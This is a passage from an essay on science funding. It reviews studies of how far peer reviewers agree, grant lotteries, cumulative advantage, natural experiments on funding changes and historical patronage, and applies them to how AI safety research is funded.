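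They also counted the papers' citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. This contrast may be partly an illusion, because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a correlation is hard to detect within such a narrow range. Studies of grants have had the same problem.

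### Reviewers of grants

Grant reviewers have a harder job than conference reviewers because they must judge work that nobody has done yet. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers scored 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The study copied the NIH's review procedure and found no agreement among reviewers about the applications' quality. Whether an application succeeded seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on what it proposed.

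Statisticians express agreement as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications. Let *v* be the variance between applications and *e* the variance from everything else. The average score of *n* reviewers then has

reliability = v / (v + e/n).

Pier and colleagues estimated a single reviewer's reliability at 0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. But NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so *v* was probably small. Suppose *e* is 2 and *v* is 1 across all applications. A single reviewer's reliability is then 0.33. If only good applications remain and *v* drops to 0.1, reliability falls to 0.05, even though the reviewers are just as careful.

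Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) showed this with real scores in *When zero may not be zero*. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for three, which is good by a common rule of thumb. When they kept only the best-scoring two-thirds, the estimate fell to exactly zero. It is therefore a mistake to cite Pier and colleagues, as some people have, as proof that peer review is completely arbitrary. Still, Erosheva and colleagues accept in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability* that telling superb applications from very good ones matters when a funder can fund fewer than one in ten.

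A larger experiment included weaker applications, though not the weakest. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) analysed 412 scientists' reviews of 48 proposals. NIH had initially rejected half of the proposals and funded them after revision, and the reviewers saw the original versions of these. Three reviewers together had a reliability of only 0.2, and it would take 12 to reach 0.5. Unlike NIH panels, the reviewers did not meet to discuss the proposals.

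The reviewers agreed most about the person applying and least about significance, which is roughly whether the problem matters. Ranking proposals on significance with a reliability of 0.5 would have taken at least 17 reviewers. This makes it less likely that a few grantmakers can settle which AI risks deserve money. They may find it easier to agree on which founders to back, but Forscher and colleagues suspect that agreement about people comes from shortcuts, such as counting publications and past grants, which would lead reviewers to agree whether or not the shortcuts work.

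Reviewers seem to agree somewhat more in ordinary grantmaking than in these experiments. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders and found average reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable habits of particular reviewers, so replacing those with unusual habits would change little. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members. A funder that wants specialists' advice on interpretability should therefore expect some disagreement among them.

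Reviewers tend to agree more about what to reject than about what to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Chance agreement explains part of the gap. If two reviewers each approved a quarter of applications at random, the second would reject 75% of what the first rejected but approve only 25% of what the first approved.

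### Drawing lots

If reviewers can weed out poor applications but can't rank the good ones, a funder could draw lots among them. Pier's group suggested this, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018). Forscher and colleagues also raised the idea, and it resembles the "triage" that did well in Avin's simulations.

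New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some exploratory grants by lottery since 2013, and the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and the British Academy later ran partial lotteries. Reviewers first remove applications that fall below a standard, and the funder then selects among the rest at random. Most applicants who answered a survey about the New Zealand scheme supported it, though most also said it had not changed how long they spent on their applications. The trials have shown that lotteries are workable, but not whether they lead to better research.

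That is hard to find out with the usual number of grants. Suppose a lottery has 50 winners and 50 losers, and five years later half of the winners and 30% of the losers have produced something important. Even that gap would be only about twice its standard error, and it would measure the effect of getting a grant rather than of choosing by lot. To compare lotteries with peer review, a funder would have to split its applications into two groups at random, choose winners by lot in one and by reviewers' rankings in the other, and compare the winners.

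A lottery can stop a reviewer from favouring a friend among the finalists, but people still choose the funding call's topics and set the standard proposals must meet to enter the draw.

### How a lucky start spreads

Attention is harder to study because we can usually observe only one history. If everyone works on interpretability, we can't see what would have happened had control become fashionable first. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this by creating several histories at once. They offered 48 unknown songs to 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were split among eight "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with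 zero downloads in each world.

The experiment measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who chose independently. In all eight worlds, popular songs led the others by more than they did among independent listeners, and the same song's share of downloads varied more from world to world than chance would explain. Both effects were larger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity.

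Better songs still did better on average. The best never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere. People inside a single world would have had trouble noticing how much a song's success could vary, because they saw only listeners converging on certain songs and could easily have taken that as proof that those songs were better. Researchers who see their colleagues converge on a topic are in the same position.

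In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), the experimenters inverted the popularity ranking for some of the 12,207 participants. For most songs the false ranking came true over time, although the very best songs eventually recovered. People who saw the false ranking also downloaded fewer songs overall. Misleading signals about popularity can therefore reduce people's interest overall as well as redirect their attention.

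Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues took the question to real websites. They gave help to randomly chosen projects and people, and compared them with similar ones that got none. University College London's *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) gives the results:

| Website | Help given | Later success | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | A donation | Attracted another donation | 39% | 70% |
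| Epinions (product reviews) | A good rating | Rated "very helpful" after two weeks | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | An award | Received another award | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org (petitions) | Twelve signatures | Attracted another signature | 52% | 66% |

The help was given at random, so quality cannot explain the differences. But 39% of the Kickstarter projects that got no help found a backer, and 30% of those that got help found no other backer, so the first donation only partly determined whether a project attracted support.

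*On Privilege and Luck, or Why Success Breeds Success* (Yong, 2014) describes a second Kickstarter test, in which the first donation helped much more than the next three combined. Of the projects with no starting donation, 32% attracted more money, compared with 74% of those with one and 87% of those with four. If research areas behave at all similarly, the difference between no funder and one matters most, so the year when nobody replaced Good Ventures in digital minds research could have hurt the field.

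The petition result was the weakest of the four. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) reported that the first experiment found no significant effect on the overall rate of signing, so they ran another with 400 petitions that differed only in small, controlled ways. This time, more early signatures led to more later ones, but the effect was small.

Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind the music experiment, told Yong that these systems are simple compared with careers or financial markets. Entering a research area can take years of training, so people probably think harder about it than about choosing a song. But researchers, unlike music listeners, have practical reasons to follow a crowd. A popular area has more mentors, jobs and colleagues, so joining it can be sensible even for someone who doubts that it is the most important. The experiments show that early luck can matter among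 people who gain little by copying each other, and it could matter more among researchers, who can gain more.

### Whether one fear drives out another

The distraction argument is that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms AI already does. It depends on the total amount of attention being more or less fixed. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about either AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. Everyone then rated the different kinds of risk.

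People who read about existential risk became more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not consistently become less worried about present harms, and in the first experiment their belief that AI could cause such harms rose by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

One result did suggest a distraction effect. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk thought present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the many hypotheses tested. The third experiment, partly meant to check the first two, found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its reported P value implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about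 0.4. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, so any distraction effect of this kind is small.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts the finding but objects to Hoes's description of existential risk as "sci-fi doom" when she announced it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, have since tested which messages move people. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Their work compares how well messages work and does not test whether one worry reduces another, so it isn't a replication. But it suggests that people who fear extinction and people who fear present harms may have more to gain from each other's campaigns than they think.

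Hoes and Gilardi measured people's views just after they read a few headlines. Worrying about one problem doesn't have to reduce a person's concern about another, but a foundation that spends money on one problem has less for others, and a minister has limited time for meetings about AI. The experiments are therefore good evidence against the distraction argument as a claim about public concern, but weak evidence about grants or legislation.

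### How far AI safety grantmakers agree

The NeurIPS design would suit AI safety grants well. Two groups of grantmakers would judge the same applications independently, and anyone could then count how many both groups chose to fund.

Existing records might already allow a rough version. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons, the platform that grew out of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's software, debate applications with each other, and funders can see records that help them judge whose recommendations to trust. A funder could estimate reliability by applying the formula above to evaluators' opinions from before any debate. Later opinions would be less useful because, as Pier's group found in earlier work, discussion can make separate panels disagree more, even though members of one panel may end up closer together.

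The evaluators' pay could also affect how much they agree. Each receives 2% of the money that donors place under their guidance. This rewards evaluators whose judgement donors value, but it gives them a reason to recommend what donors already like. Several evaluators could then agree because they are all trying to please the same few donors.

Most public evidence of disagreement is anecdotal, such as the split among reviewers of MIRI's work or Scott Alexander's exchange with Luke Muehlhauser over which groups deserved more money. These cases became known because the people involved thought them worth writing about. They show that informed grantmakers disagree, but not how often.

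Reviews of past grants instead assess whether the chosen projects worked. They would be better evidence of grantmakers' judgement if they also followed the rejected applicants, as Cortes and Lawrence did with rejected papers. If a funder found that its rejected applicants did just as well elsewhere, it would have reason to doubt its selection, or at least to consider a lottery for applications near the cut-off.

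Grantmakers could cheaply and properly test how much they agree by having two groups each choose 30 of the same 100 applications. If about half of their choices differed, as at NeurIPS, the estimate would have a standard error of about nine percentage points. That is accurate enough to distinguish 50% disagreement from 20%, but not from 60%. To learn about choices between topics, the organisers would need applications from many research areas, including some that neither group usually funds.

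None of the experiments described here randomised AI safety funding across topics, and the AI safety funders discussed so far choose their topics by judgement. A funder could run such an experiment by listing 20 topics that just meet its standard and giving $1 million to each of ten of them, chosen at random. After three years, it could compare the percentage growth in researchers between the funded and unfunded topics. If growth typically varied by 50 percentage points from topic to topic, the funded group would need to grow about 45 points more on average for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. Researchers might also move from the unfunded topics to the funded ones, which would make the grants appear to enlarge the field more than they did.

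## Measured effects of funding changes in other sciences

Funders rarely give money to people or topics at random, but events in other sciences have sometimes divided researchers almost as arbitrarily as a lottery would. Economists and sociologists use these natural experiments to separate the effect of money from the merit that attracted it. If grant winners publish ten papers each and losers publish six, the winners might have published ten anyway, because funders try to pick the better applicants. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing applicants just above and just below a funding line, where one harsher reviewer could have reversed their results. They can also compare people affected by a sudden event, such as a death or a new law, with similar people who were not. If papers fell by 30% in the affected area and by 10% in a similar one, the event probably caused a fall of about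 22% (1 − 0.7/0.9). This estimate is valid only if nobody expected the event and output in the two areas would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Researchers can check whether the two areas followed the same trend before the event, but not whether they would have continued to do so.

### The price of a change of topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied what it costs to draw scientists to a topic a funder has named. NIH lets most applicants propose their own ideas but also issues calls for particular kinds of research. The calls in the study typically set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers compared each call's wording with the earlier papers of roughly 140,000 scientists and looked at who applied.

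Whether scientists applied for funding depended much more on how close the call was to their past work than on how much money it offered. In one version of the analysis, making a call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's past work raised the chance of an application about four times as much as adding one standard deviation of money. Nearly all the response came from scientists whose work already matched the call. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) notes that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

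Myers calculated that scientists would want a fourfold increase in expected funding to change their next project by one standard deviation. A change of that size can look tiny to an outsider. In an example from the appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually similar next project, while testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about average in similarity. The difference between those two projects is the change that requires four times the expected funding. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers 2019) estimates that a 30% change of direction, which is common, costs about $4 million, more than any of NIH's usual grants pays.

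Myers also checked whether the winners went on to do what the call asked for. Unrelated limits on NIH's budget gave some applicants with equally good proposals different chances of winning. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers moved towards the call's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years.

The $4 million figure is less certain than the finding that scientists dislike changing topics. Myers inferred it from scientists' decisions about whether to apply, so it includes anything else that discouraged them from applying. NIH staff said they often used calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, and some of those gaps may exist because scientists find the topics dull or unpromising. Biomedical researchers also have a lot to give up when they change topics, since a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000.

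Myers found that the calls attracted more productive scientists, whose extra output may have more than repaid the high cost. Hardly any major funder paid scientists simply to change subject. For nearly all grants, funders expect results in the new area, even from people who first need a year to learn it.

### Who moves in when a leading scientist dies

Established researchers can influence what others study without refusing anybody a grant. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. The study used an algorithm to group papers into small subfields by content, then compared 3,076 subfields in which the dead scientists had worked with 31,142 in which similar scientists were still alive.

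After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, while everyone else published 8.6% more. These figures leave out the star's own papers. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the subfield as a whole grew slightly:

0.89 × 8.6% − 0.11 × 20.7% ≈ 5.4%.

A direct estimate gave 5.2%, though that could be chance. Grants followed the same pattern as papers. About 23% fewer NIH awards supported collaborators' work, and 12% more supported other people's. The changes grew over the years.

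Most of the new work came from people in other fields, not from the star's rivals in the same subfield. It drew on different earlier research and was unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous expert. Fewer of them entered after a star's death if the star's close collaborators could still limit access to funding or publication. Some evidence suggested that tight networks of collaborators also discouraged newcomers.

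About half the stars died after a long illness, which gave colleagues time to prepare, but sudden deaths produced a similar increase in outsiders' work. Whether the change was good is harder to judge, because citations measure other scientists' interest, and a subfield might gain exciting papers while losing a difficult project that only the star's group could finish. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to differently structured sciences such as particle physics, where a few enormous teams do most of the work.

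AI safety has tight networks too, but its own record cannot show how many outsiders they discourage.

### Winning by one or two places

The Dutch research council ranks young researchers who apply for a €250,000 grant and funds everyone above a line. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared applicants who finished one or two places above the line with those one or two places below it. The Matthew effect is the tendency for success to bring more success.

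| | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, applicants who had narrowly won a first grant had received more than twice as much money from later competitions as those who had narrowly lost, an average difference of €180,000. Yet they had not published more papers or attracted more citations. The first grant seems to have made later grants easier to win without measurably improving the research.

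Some of the gap arose because the narrow losers were less likely to apply for a mid-career grant. Among those who applied, 44% of the narrow winners succeeded, compared with 25% of the narrow losers. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a grant instead of 10%. That would close nearly a third of the gap, assuming the losers who didn't apply were as good as those who did.

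The effect of winning an early grant on later funding may be much smaller elsewhere. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) studied 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26% of early winners later won another grant, compared with 15% of early losers. Among applicants close to the funding cut-off, 20% of winners and 18% of losers did, with about a 9% chance that the true difference was zero or negative. Most of the overall gap therefore reflected differences between the applicants. Few of the programmes had a strict cut-off, so Traag and colleagues had to estimate where the cut-offs fell, and they could not see whether losers had found money from another funder.

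A statistical model that also included applicants far from the funding cutoff suggested that early winners did better later because they applied more often. It showed no consistent sign that reviewers favoured them. A funder worried about the influence of luck could start by telling applicants who narrowly missed how close they came and inviting them to apply again.

The same data cast doubt on the idea that rejection makes researchers stronger. Wang and colleagues reported in 2019 that applicants who narrowly missed funding and persisted later wrote better-cited papers than those who narrowly won it. Traag and colleagues think the likelier explanation is that rejected applicants mostly apply again when their papers are already doing well. Anyone who judges the effects of a funder's rejections by the applicants who persisted will make the same mistake.

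### Stem cells and a political limit

In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. The limit lasted until March 2009. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, studied its effect by tracking citations to 16 important stem-cell papers. They compared these with papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. American scientists had pioneered both subjects in 1998, and few laboratories could switch between them.

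The method compares growth in four groups:

(US stem cells ÷ foreign stem cells) ÷ (US RNA interference ÷ foreign RNA interference).

Suppose yearly citations to the stem-cell papers rose from 100 to 120 in the United States and from 100 to 200 abroad, while citations to the RNA papers rose from 100 to 180 in both places. The result would be (1.2/2.0) ÷ (1.8/1.8) = 0.6, so American stem-cell research would be 40% below the expected level. Using the real citations, Furman and colleagues estimated that it was 35–40% below.

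Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American research then recovered. Research at elite universities recovered almost completely, and work with foreign partners suffered less than purely American work. Furman and colleagues concluded from interviews that elite scientists had found other money, while collaboration let others contribute from countries with looser rules. The limit therefore changed who did the research for longer than it reduced the total amount.

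*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) compared the field with other areas of stem-cell and genetic research. It too found a brief lag but no significant effect on the American total over the whole period. The work became concentrated in a few states because state governments had started to pay for it. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) found no drop in the high American contribution. However, a steady share can hide a loss if the country that started a field would otherwise have pulled further ahead.

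The size of the early fall remains uncertain. If other governments spent more because the United States had stepped back, the comparison overstates the American loss. Counting citations to 16 older papers also misses anyone who left for an unconnected line of research. Even whether funding fell or rose is debatable, because Bush's policy provided the first federal money for this work. Scientists took it as a restriction because the Clinton administration had led them to expect more, so a funder's promises can influence a field before any money arrives.

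### Cancelled and interrupted grants

In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled thousands of American research grants, many because of their subjects. Patel, Liu and Jena counted 383 clinical trials that lost NIH funding between late February and mid-August of that year. These were about one in 30 of the trials they examined and had more than 74,000 participants. The count does not show how many researchers changed topic. Publications over the next few years should help, because researchers can compare cancelled projects with equally well-rated ones on subjects that officials left alone. Courts and the NIH restored some of the grants, which will complicate the comparison.

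Delays in grant funding offer a hint of what cancellations might do, since delays are milder but still ended some careers in American science. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham et al. (2024) linked university payrolls to tax and census records to study laboratories that depended on one major NIH grant. When that grant lapsed for more than 30 days, the people working there became 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40%. Around half of those people appear to have left the country permanently. Laboratories whose renewals arrive late may already have been in some trouble, so the gap may not explain the whole increase.

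Despite the 40% increase, most staff in these laboratories kept working. People with only one source of money face the greatest danger, as some independent AI safety researchers found when FTX collapsed.

### Longer grants and bolder research

The length and terms of a grant might influence research as much as its topic does. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on the NIH. The institute gives long, flexible support and tolerates early failure. *'Science by consensus' impedes scientific creativity and progress* quotes Azoulay and colleagues' description of NIH funding as having "short grant cycles, predefined deliverables, and unforgiving renewal policies".

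The institute's scientists wrote nearly twice as many papers in the top 1% for citations as the comparison predicted. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* (2026), which recommends such grants to philanthropists, notes that the scientists also explored newer subjects and that their results varied more. One would expect more failures if they were really taking risks.

This comparison is weaker than one between applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff. The institute chose people it expected to do exceptional work, and matching them with others who had similar past papers and prizes cannot account for everything its judges saw. The institute also funded them generously, so it is hard to separate the effect of more money from the effect of more patience.

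Myers and Tham (2023) offered American academics hypothetical grants with randomly chosen sizes and lengths. Longer grants made tenured professors somewhat more willing to take risks, but the effects on research strategy were small. Researchers were very reluctant to accept less money in exchange for more time. Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design affects who applies more than how the winners work. People may not predict their own behaviour well, and a survey cannot reproduce five years of secure funding. Still, a funder that wants bolder research probably has to choose bolder researchers as well as give them longer grants.

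### Whether health money follows need

The studies so far measure whether funding changes research. Medicine also has an unusually good way to judge whether funding goes to the right problems, because epidemiologists can estimate how many years of healthy life people lose to each disease through early death and disability. In 1999, Gross, Anderson and Powe compared this burden with NIH spending on 29 conditions and found a correlation of 0.62, which means that burden accounted for a little under 40% of the variation in spending. AIDS and breast cancer received more than their burden predicted, and chronic lung disease received less.

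Matching funding perfectly to the deaths each disease causes would not be ideal, because a deadly disease may offer few promising leads. Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, reports that about half the patents resulting from additional NIH money concerned diseases other than the one the money was meant for. A table of spending by disease can therefore make research look more misallocated than it is.

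Lobbying by patients' groups, which Hegde and Sampat (2015) studied in *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, explains some of the pattern. According to Myers's summary, lobbying strongly influenced which diseases Congress mentioned to NIH, and those diseases often became the subject of grants awarded through calls. But the groups also lobbied more for diseases with a greater burden and better scientific prospects, so influence from outside science can move money towards need.

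The same overlap makes the effect of lobbying hard to measure, because a disease with many patients and a promising new treatment might have received more money anyway. NIH staff also weaken political requests. After the Zika outbreak, for example, Congress asked for research on the virus, and NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call for research on dangerous pathogens. Lobbying may work less well for AI safety, because many of the people at risk don't know they are at risk or haven't been born yet.

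Which scientists get funded may matter as much as which diseases do. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) estimate that giving existing research money to the scientists who could use it best would be worth as much as increasing the budget by about 40%. This depends on their model of scientists' productivity and on someone being able to identify the productive ones in advance, which reviewers have not been very good at.

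Companies are under less pressure to follow need. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, a 2018 review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues, covered 36 studies, mostly on medicine, food and similar subjects. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and found that companies favoured work on things they could sell. Seven used internal company documents, which described efforts to steer whole fields towards topics that helped the companies in court or in politics. The other ten asked researchers about their experience and found that they were generally aware of the risk of sponsors influencing research topics.

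The internal documents are the strongest evidence of intent, though they come from companies whose conduct had attracted lawsuits or suspicion. The 19 comparisons are more representative but cannot show that sponsors changed anyone's mind. A drug company may choose to fund laboratories that already study its kind of drug. That would still alter the balance of a field, as in the earlier model of industry money, and would fit the pattern in AI companies' safety papers.

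### What a $10 million call might buy in AI safety

Myers's estimate is the easiest of these to carry over, because the multi-agent safety call of June 2026 had a fixed budget of $10 million. The calculation needs four assumptions:

- A researcher who stays close to earlier work needs a grant of $250,000, about the median for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in the 2023 count.
- Moving from another area of AI safety into multi-agent safety is a change of one standard deviation on Myers's scale.
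- AI safety researchers want the same fourfold increase in expected funding as biomedical scientists do.
- The chance of winning stays the same, so the increase has to come from larger grants.

The call could then pay for 40 people already working nearby or draw in 10 people from other areas at $1 million each. An equal split of the money would support 20 of the first group and five of the second. If funding had to only double to draw people in, $10 million would bring 20 from other areas. Even 10 would matter in such a small area. If each wrote one paper a year, they would take about two years to match the 19 papers that Silva and Oduro found for 2020–25.

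The last assumption is the easiest to change. Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of getting it. If applicants normally have a 25% chance, a guaranteed $250,000 grant is worth four times as much on average as the chance to compete for one. A grantmaker who approaches someone directly can make the grant nearly certain, so the same $10 million might move 40 people instead of 10. This is an argument for the way Coefficient Giving now looks for founders, but it works only for people the grantmakers know about.

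The fourfold figure is probably too high for newcomers, who have no laboratory to abandon and few papers on another subject. Many MATS applicants also seem willing to work in several areas. The figure could be too low for experienced researchers, whose alternative is often a salary at an AI company that an ordinary grant cannot match. Researchers' convictions could raise or lower the figure, since someone persuaded that multi-agent risks are urgent may switch to them without any financial incentive, while someone who thinks control matters more may refuse any sum.

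When a field has few funders, each one's choices have more influence. American stem-cell scientists could turn to states, universities and foreign partners, whereas a theorist in AI safety may have only two or three places to apply. An early rejection may therefore do more damage in AI safety than it did in the programmes Traag and colleagues studied. Jobs at AI companies reduce that damage for people with the right skills, though they may also move them to a different problem.

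How long the effect would last is the hardest thing to predict, because AI changes so quickly. Myers found that scientists drifted back after four or five years. If AI safety researchers did the same, a funding call made in 2026 would need a successor by about 2030. It would need one sooner if people drift back when their money runs out, since many grants in the field are shorter than NIH's. But before then, a new model could make multi-agent safety so obviously important that people stay without further grants, or it could make their funded work obsolete before they finish it.

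## Historical cases of patrons shaping a field

Studies of grant competitions usually follow researchers for a few years, but a patron's choice can affect a field for half a century. Historians have traced several such choices through letters, minutes and budgets. They mostly agree about who paid for what but disagree about what the money changed, since nobody can observe how the field would have developed without it.

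### How Rockefeller money reached molecular biology

In the early twentieth century a few private foundations paid for most academic research in the United States. CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations* describes the Rockefeller Foundation as the main supporter of basic biology before the war. During the 1920s the Rockefeller charities gave universities buildings and endowments and let them decide what to study, partly because the trustees feared being accused of dictating the course of science. Under a 1928 reorganisation, the foundation would instead pay for research projects that its officers chose.

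For three years nobody knew what the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences programme would be about. Kohler, in *The Management of Science*, describes how the foundation's president, the mathematical physicist Max Mason, persuaded the plant physiologist Herman Spoehr to run it. Spoehr proposed funding the basic science behind agriculture and forestry, including photosynthesis, but resigned in August 1931. Mason then consulted scientists at Harvard and MIT, one of whom was tempted by the job but didn't want to give up research. He eventually chose Warren Weaver, an old colleague from the University of Wisconsin, who thought the future of physical science lay in applying it to biology. Kohler concludes that the choice of fields was "a matter of historical contingency" and came from Weaver's preferences and his reading of what interested scientists at the time.

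The idea itself was less accidental, because many biologists and chemists already hoped that chemistry and physics would explain genes and embryos. Weaver first asked for a much wider programme that included psychology and the earth sciences, but Mason and the Depression cut it back. The reduced programme mostly gave grants of about $6,700 a year, usually for three years, to people who applied a physical technique to a biological problem. By the end of 1934 Weaver had chosen 39 projects, which at that rate would have cost about $260,000 a year.

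That same year the foundation asked outside experts what they thought of the programme. The chemist Henry Dakin wanted less planning and more "scientific opportunism". Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute, expected scientists to follow the grants instead of their own interests, and found it odd that mathematicians and physicists should dominate research in biology. He would have approved parts of the programme but not the whole. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's medical school and a trustee, supported the general idea but predicted decades of slow work before it produced results. Raymond Fosdick, the trustee in charge of the review, dismissed much of the experts' criticism because the foundation had settled the question of planned research in 1928. The programme continued, and the foundation selected projects more strictly.

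Fosdick wrote that if a foundation announced an interest in anthropology or astronomy, plenty of institutions would "develop a zeal" for the subject.

Some of Weaver's reasoning would be familiar to a grantmaker today. He spent little on nutrition because government agencies and drug companies already paid for it. He also declined to build up biophysics, which he called an "orphan subject". Young physicists would not enter a field without permanent jobs, and creating those jobs would have cost more than the foundation wanted to spend.

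Historians disagree about how much molecular biology owes to the Rockefeller Foundation's funding. Lily Kay argued in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993) that the foundation promoted a kind of biology that suited its hopes of managing human behaviour. Weaver's own words give her some support, since in 1934 he asked the trustees whether genetics might one day allow people to breed "superior men". Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who had taught at Caltech for twenty years, replied in Caltech's *Letters* that nature and the available instruments had set the course of the science, and that the foundation's social aims had hardly mattered. But his point about instruments doesn't settle the argument in his favour, because one of those he named was the ultracentrifuge, which separates large molecules by spinning them, and Rockefeller money had bought several of the first ones in the United States.

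Pnina Abir-Am raised a different doubt in 1982. She accepted that the Rockefeller Foundation had sped up the use of physical techniques in biology, but denied that it had done much to create the discipline that emerged in the 1960s. Four historians wrote replies. García Deister (2011), in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*, sides with Abir-Am and adds the case of how cells switch genes on and off. In 1945 Linus Pauling sent the foundation a plan for the central problems of biology, which did not include this one. François Jacob, who had been studying viruses that lie dormant in bacteria, and Jacques Monod, who had been studying how bacteria digest milk sugar, came upon it in Paris in the 1950s when they realised that their experiments showed the same thing. The foundation helped to equip Monod's laboratory, but it could not have called for proposals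 on a problem that nobody had yet formulated.

The field Weaver named also differed from the one that became famous. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, points out that Weaver's "molecular biology" of 1938 was a broad programme built around instruments, while the molecular biology of the 1950s centred on genes. One link between the two is William Astbury, a favourite grantee of Weaver's, whose Leeds laboratory took the first X-ray photographs of nucleic acids, the family of molecules that includes DNA. Rheinberger (2012), in *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, credits the foundation with a vital role in the early years, but attributes a large share of the later growth to a few local centres and to scientists who had fled the Nazis, many of whom the foundation helped to resettle.

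Weaver's grantees went on to win most of the field's early Nobel Prizes, though he had picked outstanding scientists to begin with.

The programme does poorly on agreement, since Spoehr would have funded other subjects and Flexner would have rejected the plan. The programme does better on responsiveness. Federal money for biology grew quickly after the war, and in 1951 Weaver proposed moving the foundation's money to agriculture, where it contributed to the large increases in harvests known as the Green Revolution. Fit is the hardest to judge, because molecular biology's success doesn't show what twenty years of similar support for photosynthesis would have produced.

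### Physics and the sea under military patronage

The new federal money for physics was mostly military. *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020) cites the historian Paul Forman's estimate that the military supplied 96% of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954. If the military counts as one funder, physics had the equivalent of 1.1 funders in 1949 (1 ÷ 0.96²) by the concentration measure applied earlier to AI safety. The true number was higher because the services had separate budgets and did not always want the same things.

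Forman argued in 1987 that military funding redirected physics towards devices and techniques with military uses. He thought the military mostly shaped what physicists did, although physicists believed they were using the military to pay for work they wanted to do. Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, agrees that defence agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science between 1945 and 1957. But he objects to the idea that they distorted physics, because it assumes that physics had a proper course from which the military could divert it. What physicists study has always depended partly on the society that supports them.

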